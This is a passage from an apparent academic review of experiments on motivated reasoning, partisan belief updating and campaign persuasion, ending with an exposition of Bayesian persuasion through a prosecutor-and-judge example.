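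This lopsidedness probably does not come from a wish for one's party to look good. Hill sorted signals by whether they agreed with what people already thought, and found that people who identified with a party were no more lopsided than others with the same starting beliefs. That fits the unmotivated misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model better than it fits a political motive. In about 24 per cent of the political contests, people's beliefs did not change at all. Hill kept these cases, so the 73 per cent combines people who ignored the signals with people who were much closer to Bayes' rule.

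People were more cautious in learning about their own quiz scores than about politics, and less cautious about an abstract fact in a second experiment. Their bias towards their first answers was only slightly greater for political facts. These results don't rule out a motive that affects only the first answer, because updating from that answer would look perfectly Bayesian.

### Do analytic thinkers defend their side better?

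Surveys of Americans often find that the best educated and most numerate partisans disagree most about factual questions such as the causes of climate change. One explanation is that clever people are better at defending what their side believes. Tappin and colleagues adapted Hill's design to test this explanation. They gave 501 Americans sixteen statements taken from fact-checking websites. Eight favoured the Democrats if true and eight favoured the Republicans, and four in each group were true. After judging each statement, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times in three. After all sixteen, they judged the statements again.

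If analytic ability serves partisanship, high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test should update too much after welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones. Tappin and colleagues found little evidence of this. Higher scorers tended to end up with beliefs closer to the Bayesian answer, both in this study and in a second that measured how informative people thought the signals were instead of relying on the stated accuracy.

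Kahan's experiment and this one may point in opposite directions partly because Kahan asked people to rate evidence, while Tappin and colleagues asked what they believed afterwards. People can criticize evidence and still accept it. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee judged research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women more harshly than other people did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

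The material may be another part of the explanation. A bare FALSE gives people nothing to argue with, whereas a clever partisan can find flaws in a newspaper article or a speech, and Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that this difference matters for interpreting their results. Participants also had to rely on memory in the second round, when they saw neither their earlier answers nor the signals. People who score well on the test may just have paid more attention the first time, which would bring them nearer the Bayesian answer without showing much about how they handle unwelcome news.

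### A message with nothing to learn from

People under-react to information so often that a small effect of motive is easy to miss. Thaler lists three earlier experiments in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five in which they did not. His own experiment used messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing, so any reaction would be easy to detect.

Participants first gave numerical answers to factual questions, for example about crime under Obama, choosing a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above their figure, or that it was below. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to say how likely it was that the source was True News.

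Someone who receives the message "above" already thought there was a one-half chance that the answer was above. True News would send that message if the answer was above, and Fake News would send it if the answer was below, so the two sources are equally likely to have sent it. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the person's trust in the source should not change. Someone who merely clings to earlier beliefs also has no reason to prefer "above" or "below", because both are equally far from the middle of what they believe.

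About 1,000 Americans judged messages on ten topics, nine of them political. They rated messages favouring their own party's position 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics individually and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was in between. Thaler found the same result with a new sample a year later.

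Unlike Hill's, this experiment distinguishes a motive from its Bayesian equivalent. If Lena's wish had counted only once, it would have shifted her median guess before any message came. She would still have learned nothing about a source's reliability from a message placing the truth above or below that guess, so she would have trusted both messages equally. The gap in trust that Thaler found means that the wish also had an effect when the news arrived. Perhaps it acts on every message, or perhaps people kept it out of their first answers and let it in later. The gap could also arise if participants' median guesses were not really their medians, but Thaler's checks make that unlikely.

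The effect is precisely estimated but moderate. If trust is split evenly around 50 per cent, a 9-point gap matches the effect of a message with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in each direction. Each of Hill's signals had a ratio of 3, so clear evidence should outweigh the wish even if the wish affects how people read every message. The wish can have more influence where evidence is weak or missing. Thaler's participants learned nothing useful from the messages, yet they were more likely to revise their answers away from the average answer than towards it. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler suggests that earlier wishes had helped to cause those errors, so a person's mistakes indicate what they would like to believe.

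### Learning which sources to trust

Thaler's participants never found out whether a source had been right. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants received external feedback while learning how reliable various sources were, some of them partisan. At first they processed the information with a partisan bias, but with feedback they overcame it and learned to trust credible sources from either side. Learning did not depend on whether the information was political or neutral, whether the sources were partisan, or whether participants earned money for accuracy. Greater uncertainty about the sources' reliability impaired learning.

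The early bias could be a wish that one's own side is more honest or a sincere expectation that it is, and this pattern can't distinguish the two. A Bayesian who began by trusting her party's outlets would lose that trust at the same rate as someone whose wish influenced her judgment only once. But a strong wish that returned with every message should have slowed learning about political material. Learning was not slower, so any recurring wish was weak when feedback was prompt, though outside the laboratory readers rarely learn within minutes whether a news story was true.

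### Changing the order

Hill, Thaler, and Tappin and colleagues all gained precision by using messages that nobody meets in ordinary life. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work on the kinds of endorsements and arguments voters read. They used the fact that a Bayesian who gets the same information in a different order ends up with the same belief.

This is true even if one item changes the meaning of another. Suppose a favourable reason is conclusive if the voter's own party backs a measure and worthless if it doesn't. The voter starts out 50 per cent confident that the measure is good, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her party backs it. If she sees the reason first, her confidence rises to 75 per cent, and then to 100 when she learns that her party is in favour. If she learns of the endorsement first, her confidence stays at 50 per cent, and then rises to 100 when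 she sees the reason.

A motivated reader might ignore some of the reasons she dislikes. Suppose each reason shifts support by 2 points, and readers who already know their party's position ignore half of the reasons they dislike. A reason for the measure then adds 2 points of support among people whose party backs it and an average of 1 among people whose party opposes it. A reason against the measure lowers support by an average of 1 point in the first group and by 2 in the second. Either way, the gap between the groups is 1 point wider than if they had read the reason before learning their party's position. Little and Nunnari looked for this extra gap.

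For their first experiment, which used party endorsements, the experimenters recruited 1,500 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, through the survey recruitment website Prolific. Each participant considered six propositions, such as a 2024 Colorado measure to introduce ranked-choice voting. Because every proposition had split both parties, the experimenters could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants said how likely they were to vote for each measure before and after seeing the politicians' positions and one short reason, which were shown in random order.

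People rated a reason about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it agreed with their initial view, and an endorsement by their own party instead of the other raised support by about 12 points. A voter with no desire to reach a particular conclusion could show both effects. The endorsement's effect was 0.8 points smaller when it came before the reasons, which was not significantly different from zero. Memory tests at the end of the survey gave no clear sign that people who knew the endorsement remembered congenial reasons better.

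### What a missing order effect can show

Little and Nunnari call this null result reasonably precise because the order effect could be at most about 1 point, compared with 12 for the endorsement. But a single reason changed support by only about 2.4 points, since replacing an unfavourable reason with a favourable one changed it by about 4.7. Even readers who ignored every unwelcome reason would therefore have produced an order effect of only roughly 2.4 points. The experiment rules out readers ignoring all the reasons they disliked, but it can't rule out their ignoring up to about four in ten.

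Some kinds of motive would produce no order effect, however large the sample. If a wish alters only the prior, later information has its normal effect in any order. Little and Nunnari think no design could readily detect such a wish, but they consider it less harmful in the long run because people with different wishes converge as evidence builds up. Order would also make no difference if readers went back over the reasons after learning the endorsement and dismissed the unwelcome ones. Little and Nunnari assume people seldom do this, because it takes effort and people cannot reconsider reasons they did not commit to memory.

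The wish may also have influenced people before they saw the endorsement. Democrats who liked a measure expected the share of Democrats among its backers to be about 20 points higher than Democrats who disliked it expected. If people already assume that their party agrees with them, showing the endorsement first does little to activate the wish. And since everyone saw the same items, the experiment doesn't test what happens when people choose what to read.

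Even if there had been an order effect, it would not have settled the matter, because memory could also produce one. People remember the beginning and end of a series better than the middle, and they recall a vague passage better if they know beforehand what it is about. Little and Nunnari reduced the effect of position on memory by always putting the endorsement first or last.

### When people have to argue

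The second experiment, which assigned people a side to argue, did find an order effect. Another 1,500 Americans, about 60 per cent of them Democrats, each considered three propositions. The experimenters later compared one of each person's arguments with someone else's and paid the more persuasive writer a bonus.

The gap in support between the two sides was about 7 points when people learned their side after reading the four pieces of information, and nearly 12 when they learned it before. The difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of 1.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on what people thought others would support was about half as large.

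Filtering is unlikely to explain the whole 4.7-point effect. Going from wholly unfavourable to wholly favourable information raised support by about 10 points over four items, so each item was worth about 1.3 points. Ignoring every unwelcome item would then add about 5 points to the gap. For filtering alone to produce the effect, people who knew their side would have had to disregard nearly everything against it, unless they also gave extra weight to what they liked. The memory tests don't suggest filtering that strong. Knowing one's side early improved recall of helpful phrases by 1.7 points relative to unhelpful ones, which was not statistically significant.

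Little and Nunnari offer a plausible explanation for the rest of the gap. People who learn their side early seem to move towards it twice, once when they are told and again when they write the argument. People who learn it late are told and write at about the same time, and they appear to move little more than writing alone would have moved them. The part of the gap that opened during the reading, about 2 points, is consistent with people filtering what they read, but it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in detail beforehand.

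The filter may simply be attention. A barrister preparing a case looks for useful material without needing to want the client to be innocent. The arguments that people wrote fit this explanation, since they used more of the helpful information when they had known, while reading it, what they would use it for. Little and Nunnari mention work by Zhang and Rand in which paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue. If attention explains the whole effect, people come to believe their own case because they have been thinking about it, and the explanation doesn't require the directional motive of the formal models, in which one conclusion is more pleasant than another.

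### Situations and people

Little and Nunnari found that knowing one's side early widened the gap by about 2 to 6 points in every subgroup they examined. Partly for this reason, they tentatively conclude that the situation, here having to argue, matters more than the person.

Other work supports this conclusion. Earlier experiments that assigned people a side to argue usually found a larger effect when people knew their side before seeing the evidence. Pace and colleagues found no similar order effect, but their experiment ended in a decision about what to consume and involved no arguing. However, the comparison between arguing and evaluating relies on two separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The second gave people four items to filter instead of one, so the same filter could have produced twice the distortion there, about 5 points at most compared with 2.4. A fairer comparison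 would give readers and arguers the same four items within one experiment. The evidence about personal traits is limited to the few that Little and Nunnari measured, and they acknowledge that others might matter. Thaler, whose participants only judged messages, did find a bigger gap among stronger partisans.

If Little and Nunnari are right about how arguing affects beliefs, the people most prone to motivated reasoning may be those who argue for a living. Most research on bias and democracy has looked at ordinary voters. Politicians, activists and their staff have more reason to be accurate, but also more reason to want particular answers, and they spend their days making one side's case. Little and Nunnari have not tested this on professionals. They also suggest having people argue against their own view to reduce polarisation, which goes further than listening to the other side.

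## Who changes their mind after political information

Researchers measure how far ordinary political messages move people by showing an article, video or advertisement to a randomly chosen group and comparing its opinions with those of people who did not see it. The models predict different results. People with vague priors should usually change their opinions most. Some motives should weaken everyone's response, while a wish that affects how people weigh each new message should make the two parties respond by different amounts.

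### The case for resistance

For decades the best-known experiments suggested that people with strong views hardly change them in response to evidence, or shift away from what the evidence supports. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment in which students read mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming more opposed. But because everyone read mixed evidence, the experiment could not show how they would have responded to evidence pointing only one way.

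Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave people balanced sets of arguments on contested issues such as gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, worked harder to rebut the other side's, and preferred to read arguments they agreed with, and their opinions hardened. Taber and Lodge had chosen arguments that would provoke strong feelings because they doubted that "cold" ones would arouse a partisan motive.

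The content of those arguments makes the result hard to interpret. Kim's *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* quotes one that defends gun rights by noting how few young children die in handgun accidents. A supporter of gun control may reject it because she cares more about those children than about the right to own a gun, even if she has no wish to defend her party.

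In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had participants read mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Little and colleagues' three cases rule out this kind of backfire, so their models would describe political belief badly if it were common.

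### The search for backfire

Backfire, where information pushes people further from the position it supports, turned out to be rare. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised topics where they would expect backfire, and found none. A few findings of backfire have held up better. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that correcting a vaccine myth lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to vaccination, and that a second study found the same.

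Guess and Coppock ran three experiments. They could not observe whether a message backfired for any single person, because nobody can both see a message and not see it. An average shift towards the message may also hide a minority who moved away from it. So they looked separately at the people most likely to resist. They also checked whether opinions spread out after a message, as they would if some people moved towards it and others away.

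The first experiment was a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs from an invented academic article in which states with strict gun laws had less gun crime, and others saw graphs in which those states had more. Neither version had a clear effect on a combined measure of gun policy views. On a simple question about stricter laws, the graphs showing more gun crime lowered support by about 7 points among people who had favoured such laws, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points among people who had opposed them.

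In the second study, 1,169 people each watched two videos about the minimum wage. The table compares people who saw two videos arguing for the same side with people who saw one for each side.

| Outcome and videos | Opponents of a rise | Moderates | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred wage, after two videos for a rise | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Preferred wage, after two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |
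| Support on a 1–7 scale, after two for | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Support on a 1–7 scale, after two against | −0.13 | −0.66 | −0.48 |

Every group moved in the direction of the videos on both measures, though the smallest shift, −0.13, is indistinguishable from zero. Which group was easiest to persuade depended on the measure. After the videos for a rise, opponents moved least in dollars and most on the seven-point scale. Much of this difference is probably due to the scale's upper limit. Supporters who saw one video from each side already averaged 6.3 out of 7, so supporters had little room to move up the scale but could still name a higher wage.

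The third experiment adapted the death penalty materials from 1979 and gave some of its 686 participants two reports pointing the same way. Among both supporters and opponents, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after two reports in favour of the death penalty than after two against it. Attitudes to the death penalty itself differed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. On both measures, supporters moved more after unwelcome reports than after welcome ones. This fits the normal model, in which a message has more effect the further it is from the prior mean.

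Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign, and 11 were statistically significant. Opinions spread out slightly in the minimum wage study, but that could also happen if everyone moved in the expected direction by different amounts. *Errata*, a later check of the results against the stored data, corrects several figures, including the numbers of participants, without changing any conclusion. The published article used a statistical model of each person's response, which estimated that positive information had a positive effect on 93 per cent of people. In ten reruns, the figure was between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent.

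### What parallel movement implies

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues from many experiments that the same information shifts the opinions of all kinds of people in the same direction and by about the same amount. A typical op-ed, video or research summary moves opinion by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains.

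In one experiment, Coppock and his collaborators had people read an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. They ran it with about 1,000 people recruited online and again with policy professionals in Washington. Among people who did not read the op-ed, Democrats and Republicans differed by just over one point on a seven-point scale in the online group and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. In both groups, the op-ed moved Democrats and Republicans towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

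Coppock distinguishes changing one's view on a policy from liking the message or the person who sends it. Someone who argues with an uncle may like him much less and still shift slightly towards his view on border spending. Coppock also sets aside cues about which side a group takes, which can push people away from a policy. So his claim that people's views move in parallel applies to information, and a message that mostly tells people whom they would be agreeing with may divide them.

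Coppock's finding that supporters and opponents move in parallel is hard to reconcile with a strong wish that acts on every message. Thaler's participants trusted news as though wanting an answer to be true multiplied its odds by about 1.2. An argument that takes a neutral listener from 50 to 55 per cent has a likelihood ratio of only 1.22, so a wish as strong as the one Thaler found would take a supporter from 50 to 59 per cent and leave an opponent at about 50.

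Researchers could easily miss a person's wish for their opinion to match their affinity. With δ = 1, the favourable report of s = 2 moves Priya, the open-minded supporter, by 0.34. It moves Owen, who shares her prior but opposes the politician, by 0.89, because he starts further from the report. In this model a motive makes both of them less responsive, yet Owen moves more than Priya even though he dislikes the message and she likes it. Partisans who accept unwelcome information may therefore still have a motive. To detect this one, a researcher would need to know how far they would have moved without it.

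Equal average movement is also weak evidence about prior uncertainty, because the averages could match even if the uncertain members of each party did nearly all the moving. The size of the effect is a little more informative. If someone at 50 on a 100-point scale reads an op-ed that amounts to a message at 100 and moves 5 points toward it, K is 0.1, so σ² is nine times τ². But either a firm prior or a weak op-ed could produce that ratio.

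The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) divides people by how extreme their opinions were beforehand. After the two videos in favour of raising the minimum wage, people with extreme opinions raised their preferred wage by $0.71 and others by $1.73, but on the seven-point scale the two groups moved by almost the same amount, 0.60 and 0.61. One result, on the combined measure of gun policy, suggested backfire, but it came from people who considered the issue unimportant, who should be the least defensive according to theories of resistance. That result was only weakly significant, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

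Extremity is also a poor measure of confidence. Druckman (2022) concludes in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* that attitudes are harder to change when people are more certain of them or consider them more important, though the size of this effect is unclear.

### Familiar and unfamiliar candidates

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. They also ran nine new experiments, which again averaged zero. Campaigns persuaded voters only in two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate had taken unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the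 effect immediately, but that effect later faded.

Voters may ignore campaigns out of loyalty to their party, or because by the autumn they already know so much that one more message adds little. Druckman warns that the null results fit both explanations. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested these explanations during the 2020 presidential election with four survey experiments, in which 113,742 people saw some of 291 messages. Voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been president for nearly four years. If party loyalty were the obstacle, voters should have resisted messages about both men similarly. Broockman and Kalla found that information about Biden was more persuasive than information about Trump.

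This is some of the best evidence that prior uncertainty matters, because it compares two beliefs held by the same electorate. A voter can be as certain as Carl about Trump and as uncertain as Una about Biden. An equally surprising and reliable report would then move their estimate of Biden four times as far. Because the voters are the same, differences in personality or party cannot explain the gap.

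A ceiling effect is also an unlikely explanation, because praise of Biden and criticism of Trump push a voter towards the same choice and so leave equal room to move. But familiarity measures confidence only indirectly, and it wasn't randomly assigned. Voters may also have felt more strongly about Trump, and a strong wish to hold beliefs that match one's affinity weakens the response to information, just as a precise prior does. The messages must have differed too, since nobody can say exactly the same things about both men.

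Uncertain voters may be easier to persuade but hard to find. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, a summary of their field research, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters, ran experiments early in a campaign to identify groups of voters it could persuade. Those groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

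Voters who know little about politics do not always respond strongly to political messages. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Trump. Over eight months it reached persuadable voters with low or moderate political information in five battleground states. It had no effect on turnout on average, but the effect differed between groups of voters. Turnout is an indirect measure of belief, since an advertisement may change what people think of a candidate without changing whether they vote.

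Survey experiments may overstate what campaigns achieve. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that these experiments isolate a message from the noise of a real election, often when voters' partisan identities are not fully active. Campaigns still use them. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues analysed a complete archive of 146 such tests, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, so selective publication could not distort the results. The advertisements' effects differed by small but politically meaningful amounts.

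### Distance from the prior

A message can fail to persuade people because it is too far from what they already believe. Christensen's *Optimal Persuasion under Confirmation Bias* models this by letting the noise variance σ² in the normal model grow with the distance d between the message and the prior mean. Suppose the prior variance τ² is 1. If σ² is always 1, the listener moves half the distance to the message. If σ² = 1 + d, the shift is d/(2 + d), which grows with d but never reaches 1. If σ² = e^d, the shift is d/(1 + e^d), which peaks at 0.28 when d is about 1.3 and drops to 0.14 when d is 3, so past the peak a more extreme claim persuades less.

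To test this, Christensen asked about 4,000 Americans how many manufacturing jobs the country would gain or lose by joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Each then read a prediction from Democrats or Republicans in Congress that was more pessimistic than their own estimate by a random amount, from nothing to 3 million jobs. For example, someone who expected a loss of 0.5 million jobs and was assigned a gap of 0.8 million would read a prediction of a 1.3 million loss. If everyone had read the same prediction, poorly informed people might have had both weaker priors and estimates further from it, which would have made distant claims look more persuasive than they are.

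People rated predictions as less credible the further they lay from their own estimate, up to a distance of about 2 million jobs, with a drop of about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on belief change is weaker. In Christensen's preregistered analysis, distance had no significant effect on how much people changed their estimates. The 105 people who read a prediction identical to their own estimate became markedly more pessimistic, for reasons Christensen could not explain. When he accounted for this group separately, the shift in estimates peaked at 0.54 million jobs for predictions 1.9 million away and fell to 0.42 million for predictions 3 million away.

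The pattern is plausible but needs a fresh test, because Christensen found it only after changing the analysis. It can also arise without motivated reasoning, since a listener who is unsure whether a source is competent can reasonably take a wild claim as a sign that it isn't, as Nadia did with the commentator. Christensen did not measure how confident people were in their first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether uncertain people tolerate claims further from that estimate.

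### Measuring confidence directly

Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, asked people for a party's most likely vote share, then a lower and an upper bound, and then the probability that the true figure lay outside those bounds. From the answers they could estimate each person's full belief distribution, including how uncertain the person was.

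In the first experiment, 1,388 people learned about an imaginary district. They saw 100 results from similar districts, which suggested either a close race or a clear lead, and then three polls of 1,000 voters each. In the close race, the past results carried about as much information as 120 poll respondents. People's priors reflected about 30 per cent of this information, equivalent to 36 respondents, and they treated each poll of 1,000 voters as if it had about 110. The first poll therefore had a weight of 110/146, or 75 per cent, in their updated estimates. People discounted the polls as if polling errors were about three times larger than random sampling would produce, but still relied on the polls more than on their priors.

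A second experiment with 2,000 people, just before the 2020 election, named the parties and attributed the polls to Fox News or MSNBC. Partisans followed the polls when their own candidate was ahead and relied more on their priors when the candidate was behind. They did not treat the unwelcome polls as less precise. Wanting a candidate to win here looks like having a firmer prior, even though everyone had seen the same past results. The experimenters varied where people's priors lay much more than how sure people were, so the experiment does not directly test whether uncertain people move further. Asking the same questions before a real political message would allow such a test.

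### When partisans feel adversarial

Kim asked whether the older experiments had found resistance because they made people angry. In Kim's first experiment, 1,514 Americans recruited online read either an article about the Affordable Care Act's effect on health costs or an unrelated text. The articles argued for or against the act and used strong or weak evidence. Both parties considered health costs important, so different values were unlikely to explain different reactions.

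Partisans moved towards the articles' position whichever side the articles favoured. All eight estimates for uncongenial information were statistically significant, compared with five of the eight for congenial information. On average the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes by about 4 points out of 100. Stronger evidence produced larger shifts but did not change the amount of bias. After 80 and 160 days most of the effects had faded, and those of congenial information had faded at least as fast as those of uncongenial information. That counts against selective forgetting of bad news, the mechanism in Bénabou and Tirole's model. A further experiment on the economy, with a follow-up after ten days, gave similar results.

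In the second experiment, the 4,506 participants, apart from those who leaned towards neither party, began by writing either about why they were dissatisfied with their own party or about why they preferred it and disliked the other. The second task left a gap in warmth towards the two parties that was 6 to 7 degrees wider, on a 100-degree scale, than the first task did. Participants then read either an article in civil language or a version with the same facts that included insults such as "idiotic".

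| Context | Shift after congenial information | Shift after uncongenial information |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical writing task and civil article | 4 points | 6 points |
| Partisan writing task, insults, or both | 7 points | 3 points |

After reading the same article, the parties drew slightly closer in the calm condition but moved about 5 points further apart in the hostile ones. Kim simulated how an unbiased Bayesian would respond to incongruent information, and the results closely matched the calm condition but not the hostile ones.

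The insults allow another explanation, because readers may reasonably trust a writer less for using them. The writing task is stronger evidence. A civil article in favour of the act moved Republicans by 6 points if they had written criticism of their own party, but it did not move those who had written about disliking the Democrats. The tasks were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar priors, and both read the same article.

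The results fit a wish that acts on each message better than they fit two other kinds of motive. A wish to match one's affinity would have weakened the response to congenial information too, but that response grew. A wish that acts once on the whole belief would have shifted the views of people who read only the unrelated text, but the writing task did not change their views of the act. If the attitude scale worked like a probability near 50 per cent, which is only a rough approximation, shifts of 7 and 3 points would imply a wish that multiplies the odds by about 1.08. In log odds, that is less than half as strong as Thaler's.

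Both samples came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Kim's second experiment had no later follow-up, so it does not show whether the effect of hostility lasted. Asking people in the calm condition to criticise their own party may have made them unusually receptive, but people in the first experiment, who had no writing task, responded in much the same way. Kim suspects that ordinary political argument is closer to the hostile condition. If so, partisans usually move less than they do in typical survey experiments.

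Evidence from outside elections supports the same conclusion. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review studies in which information changed beliefs that people were motivated to hold, especially when it conveyed a clear scientific consensus or when people trusted science. They add that such effects are often limited, perhaps because the information doesn't change the underlying identity or ideology.

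### Is there a persuadable type?

If persuasion depends heavily on the situation, stable personality traits may predict little. *A Persuadable Type?* (Nai, Schemeil and Valli, 2023) looked for traits that make people persuadable. The researchers asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions on slowing the economy to limit climate change and on free trade, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person then read a counterargument to their own view, attributed to a bipartisan expert report, and answered again.

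On both issues about 48 per cent did not change their answer, 43 per cent moved towards the counterargument, and 8 to 9 per cent moved away. Of those who moved towards it, between a quarter and a third crossed to the other side. The 43 per cent overstates persuasion, because some people would have given a different answer the second time anyway, and everyone read a counterargument, so there is no comparison group to show how many. If all the movement away was due to chance, and chance moved equally many people towards the argument, roughly 35 per cent moved because of what they read. Even that may be too high, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which here would count as persuasion.

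Personality had weak and sometimes contradictory effects. Conscientious people rated the counterarguments as more reasonable but were less likely to be swayed. Extraverts rated them as less reasonable, yet those who moved were more likely to change sides. Narcissistic people moved somewhat more, and agreeable people were less likely to change sides. Openness to experience, the trait that sounds most like open-mindedness, had no clear effect on either outcome. Nai and colleagues measured each of the five main traits with only two questionnaire items, tested many relationships, and left out people who had moved away from the argument, so a result like the one for narcissism could easily fail to replicate.

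People who score high on actively open-minded thinking should match the strength of their opinions to the strength of the evidence, so a careful study should change their views a lot and a slogan hardly at all. An experiment with only one message could therefore find that the trait raises persuasion, lowers it or makes no difference, depending on how good the message was. A fairer test would vary the quality of the evidence and measure whether high scorers respond more to the difference.

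Dogmatic people may differ mainly in how much evidence they look for. *Dogmatism Manifests in Lowered Information Search under Uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) used a perceptual task in which nobody had a political reason to prefer an answer. More than 700 people across two samples made a first judgement and could then request additional helpful information before making a final one. Participants who scored higher on a dogmatism questionnaire were about as accurate at first, but they requested information less often and their final answers were less accurate. Their requests also depended less on how unsure they felt.

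This kind of dogmatism is different from a small τ². A person can have a vague prior, and so be open-minded in the model's sense, but never look for the report that would change their mind. Most persuasion experiments would not detect this, because researchers give every participant the message.

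## How a strategic persuader uses a receiver's prior and motives

Lawyers, advertisers and campaigns choose messages to get a result, whereas the researchers in most of the experiments described so far chose them to learn about the people who read them. These persuaders can choose better messages if they know what the receiver believes and wants, and the receiver may be aware of this.

### The prosecutor and the judge

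In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a persuader can gain by trying to influence a Bayesian receiver who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a judge initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome.

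Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the report is "guilty" for 30 + 30 = 60 of them. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the report raises the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt to exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60 even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

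No investigation can do better, because a Bayesian's updated beliefs must average to her prior. If she convicts with probability C, her belief is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she doesn't, so 0.5C cannot exceed 0.3. With a prior p and a threshold t, the highest possible conviction rate is p/t, which is 20 per cent for a judge who starts at 0.1. To convict, she needs a report with a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 7/3 for the judge at 0.3, so the investigation can produce a guilty report for at most one innocent defendant in nine.

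The prosecutor's investigation doesn't change the judge's belief on average. If he earned a fixed amount for every percentage point she assigned to guilt, no investigation would help him. He gains because she convicts once she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or higher. Favorable evidence leads her to convict, and he loses nothing when the evidence is unfavorable because she would have acquitted without the investigation.

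By the same reasoning, a persuader can gain more from an uncertain receiver. Una and Carl both start with an estimate of 0 for the politician's competence, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose that each votes for the politician if their estimate reaches 1, and that a campaign can commission any inquiry if it publishes the result. Its best inquiry for each voter reports only whether competence is above a cut-off, set so that the average competence above it is exactly 1 under that voter's prior. Judged by those priors, this inquiry would win Una's vote 70 per cent of the time and Carl's only 6 per cent. But a voter who is as confident as Carl and starts at 0.9 would vote for the politician 90 per cent of the time, so distance from the threshold can again matter more than confidence.

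The prosecutor has to know the judge's prior and her threshold, and overestimating her prior hurts him more than underestimating it. If he designs the investigation for a prior of 0.3 and hers is 0.28, a "guilty" report raises her belief in guilt only to 0.48, which is below her threshold, so she never convicts. If he designs it for 0.28 and hers is 0.3, he still gets a conviction 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent had he known her prior.

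The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. She convicts all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, so 70 verdicts in 100 are correct, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The rule that he must report honestly could help her, and it also helps him. If he could rewrite an "innocent" report as "guilty", he always would, so the judge would learn nothing from a "guilty" report and would acquit everyone. A stricter standard could also help her. If she could commit to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation would win 33 per cent of cases, and 97 verdicts in 100 would be correct.

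The third is an opponent. Suppose a defence lawyer can order a further test under the same rules. The "guilty" report leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5, so the lawyer could order a test that rarely proves guilt and otherwise finds nothing. Nearly every time, it would find nothing and her belief would fall just below the threshold for conviction. If the prosecutor's report left her at 0.75, the lawyer could still cut the chance of conviction to about one half. A further test can't change her belief once she is certain, so the prosecutor can do no better than a perfect investigation, which makes every verdict correct.

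### A judge who wants to convict

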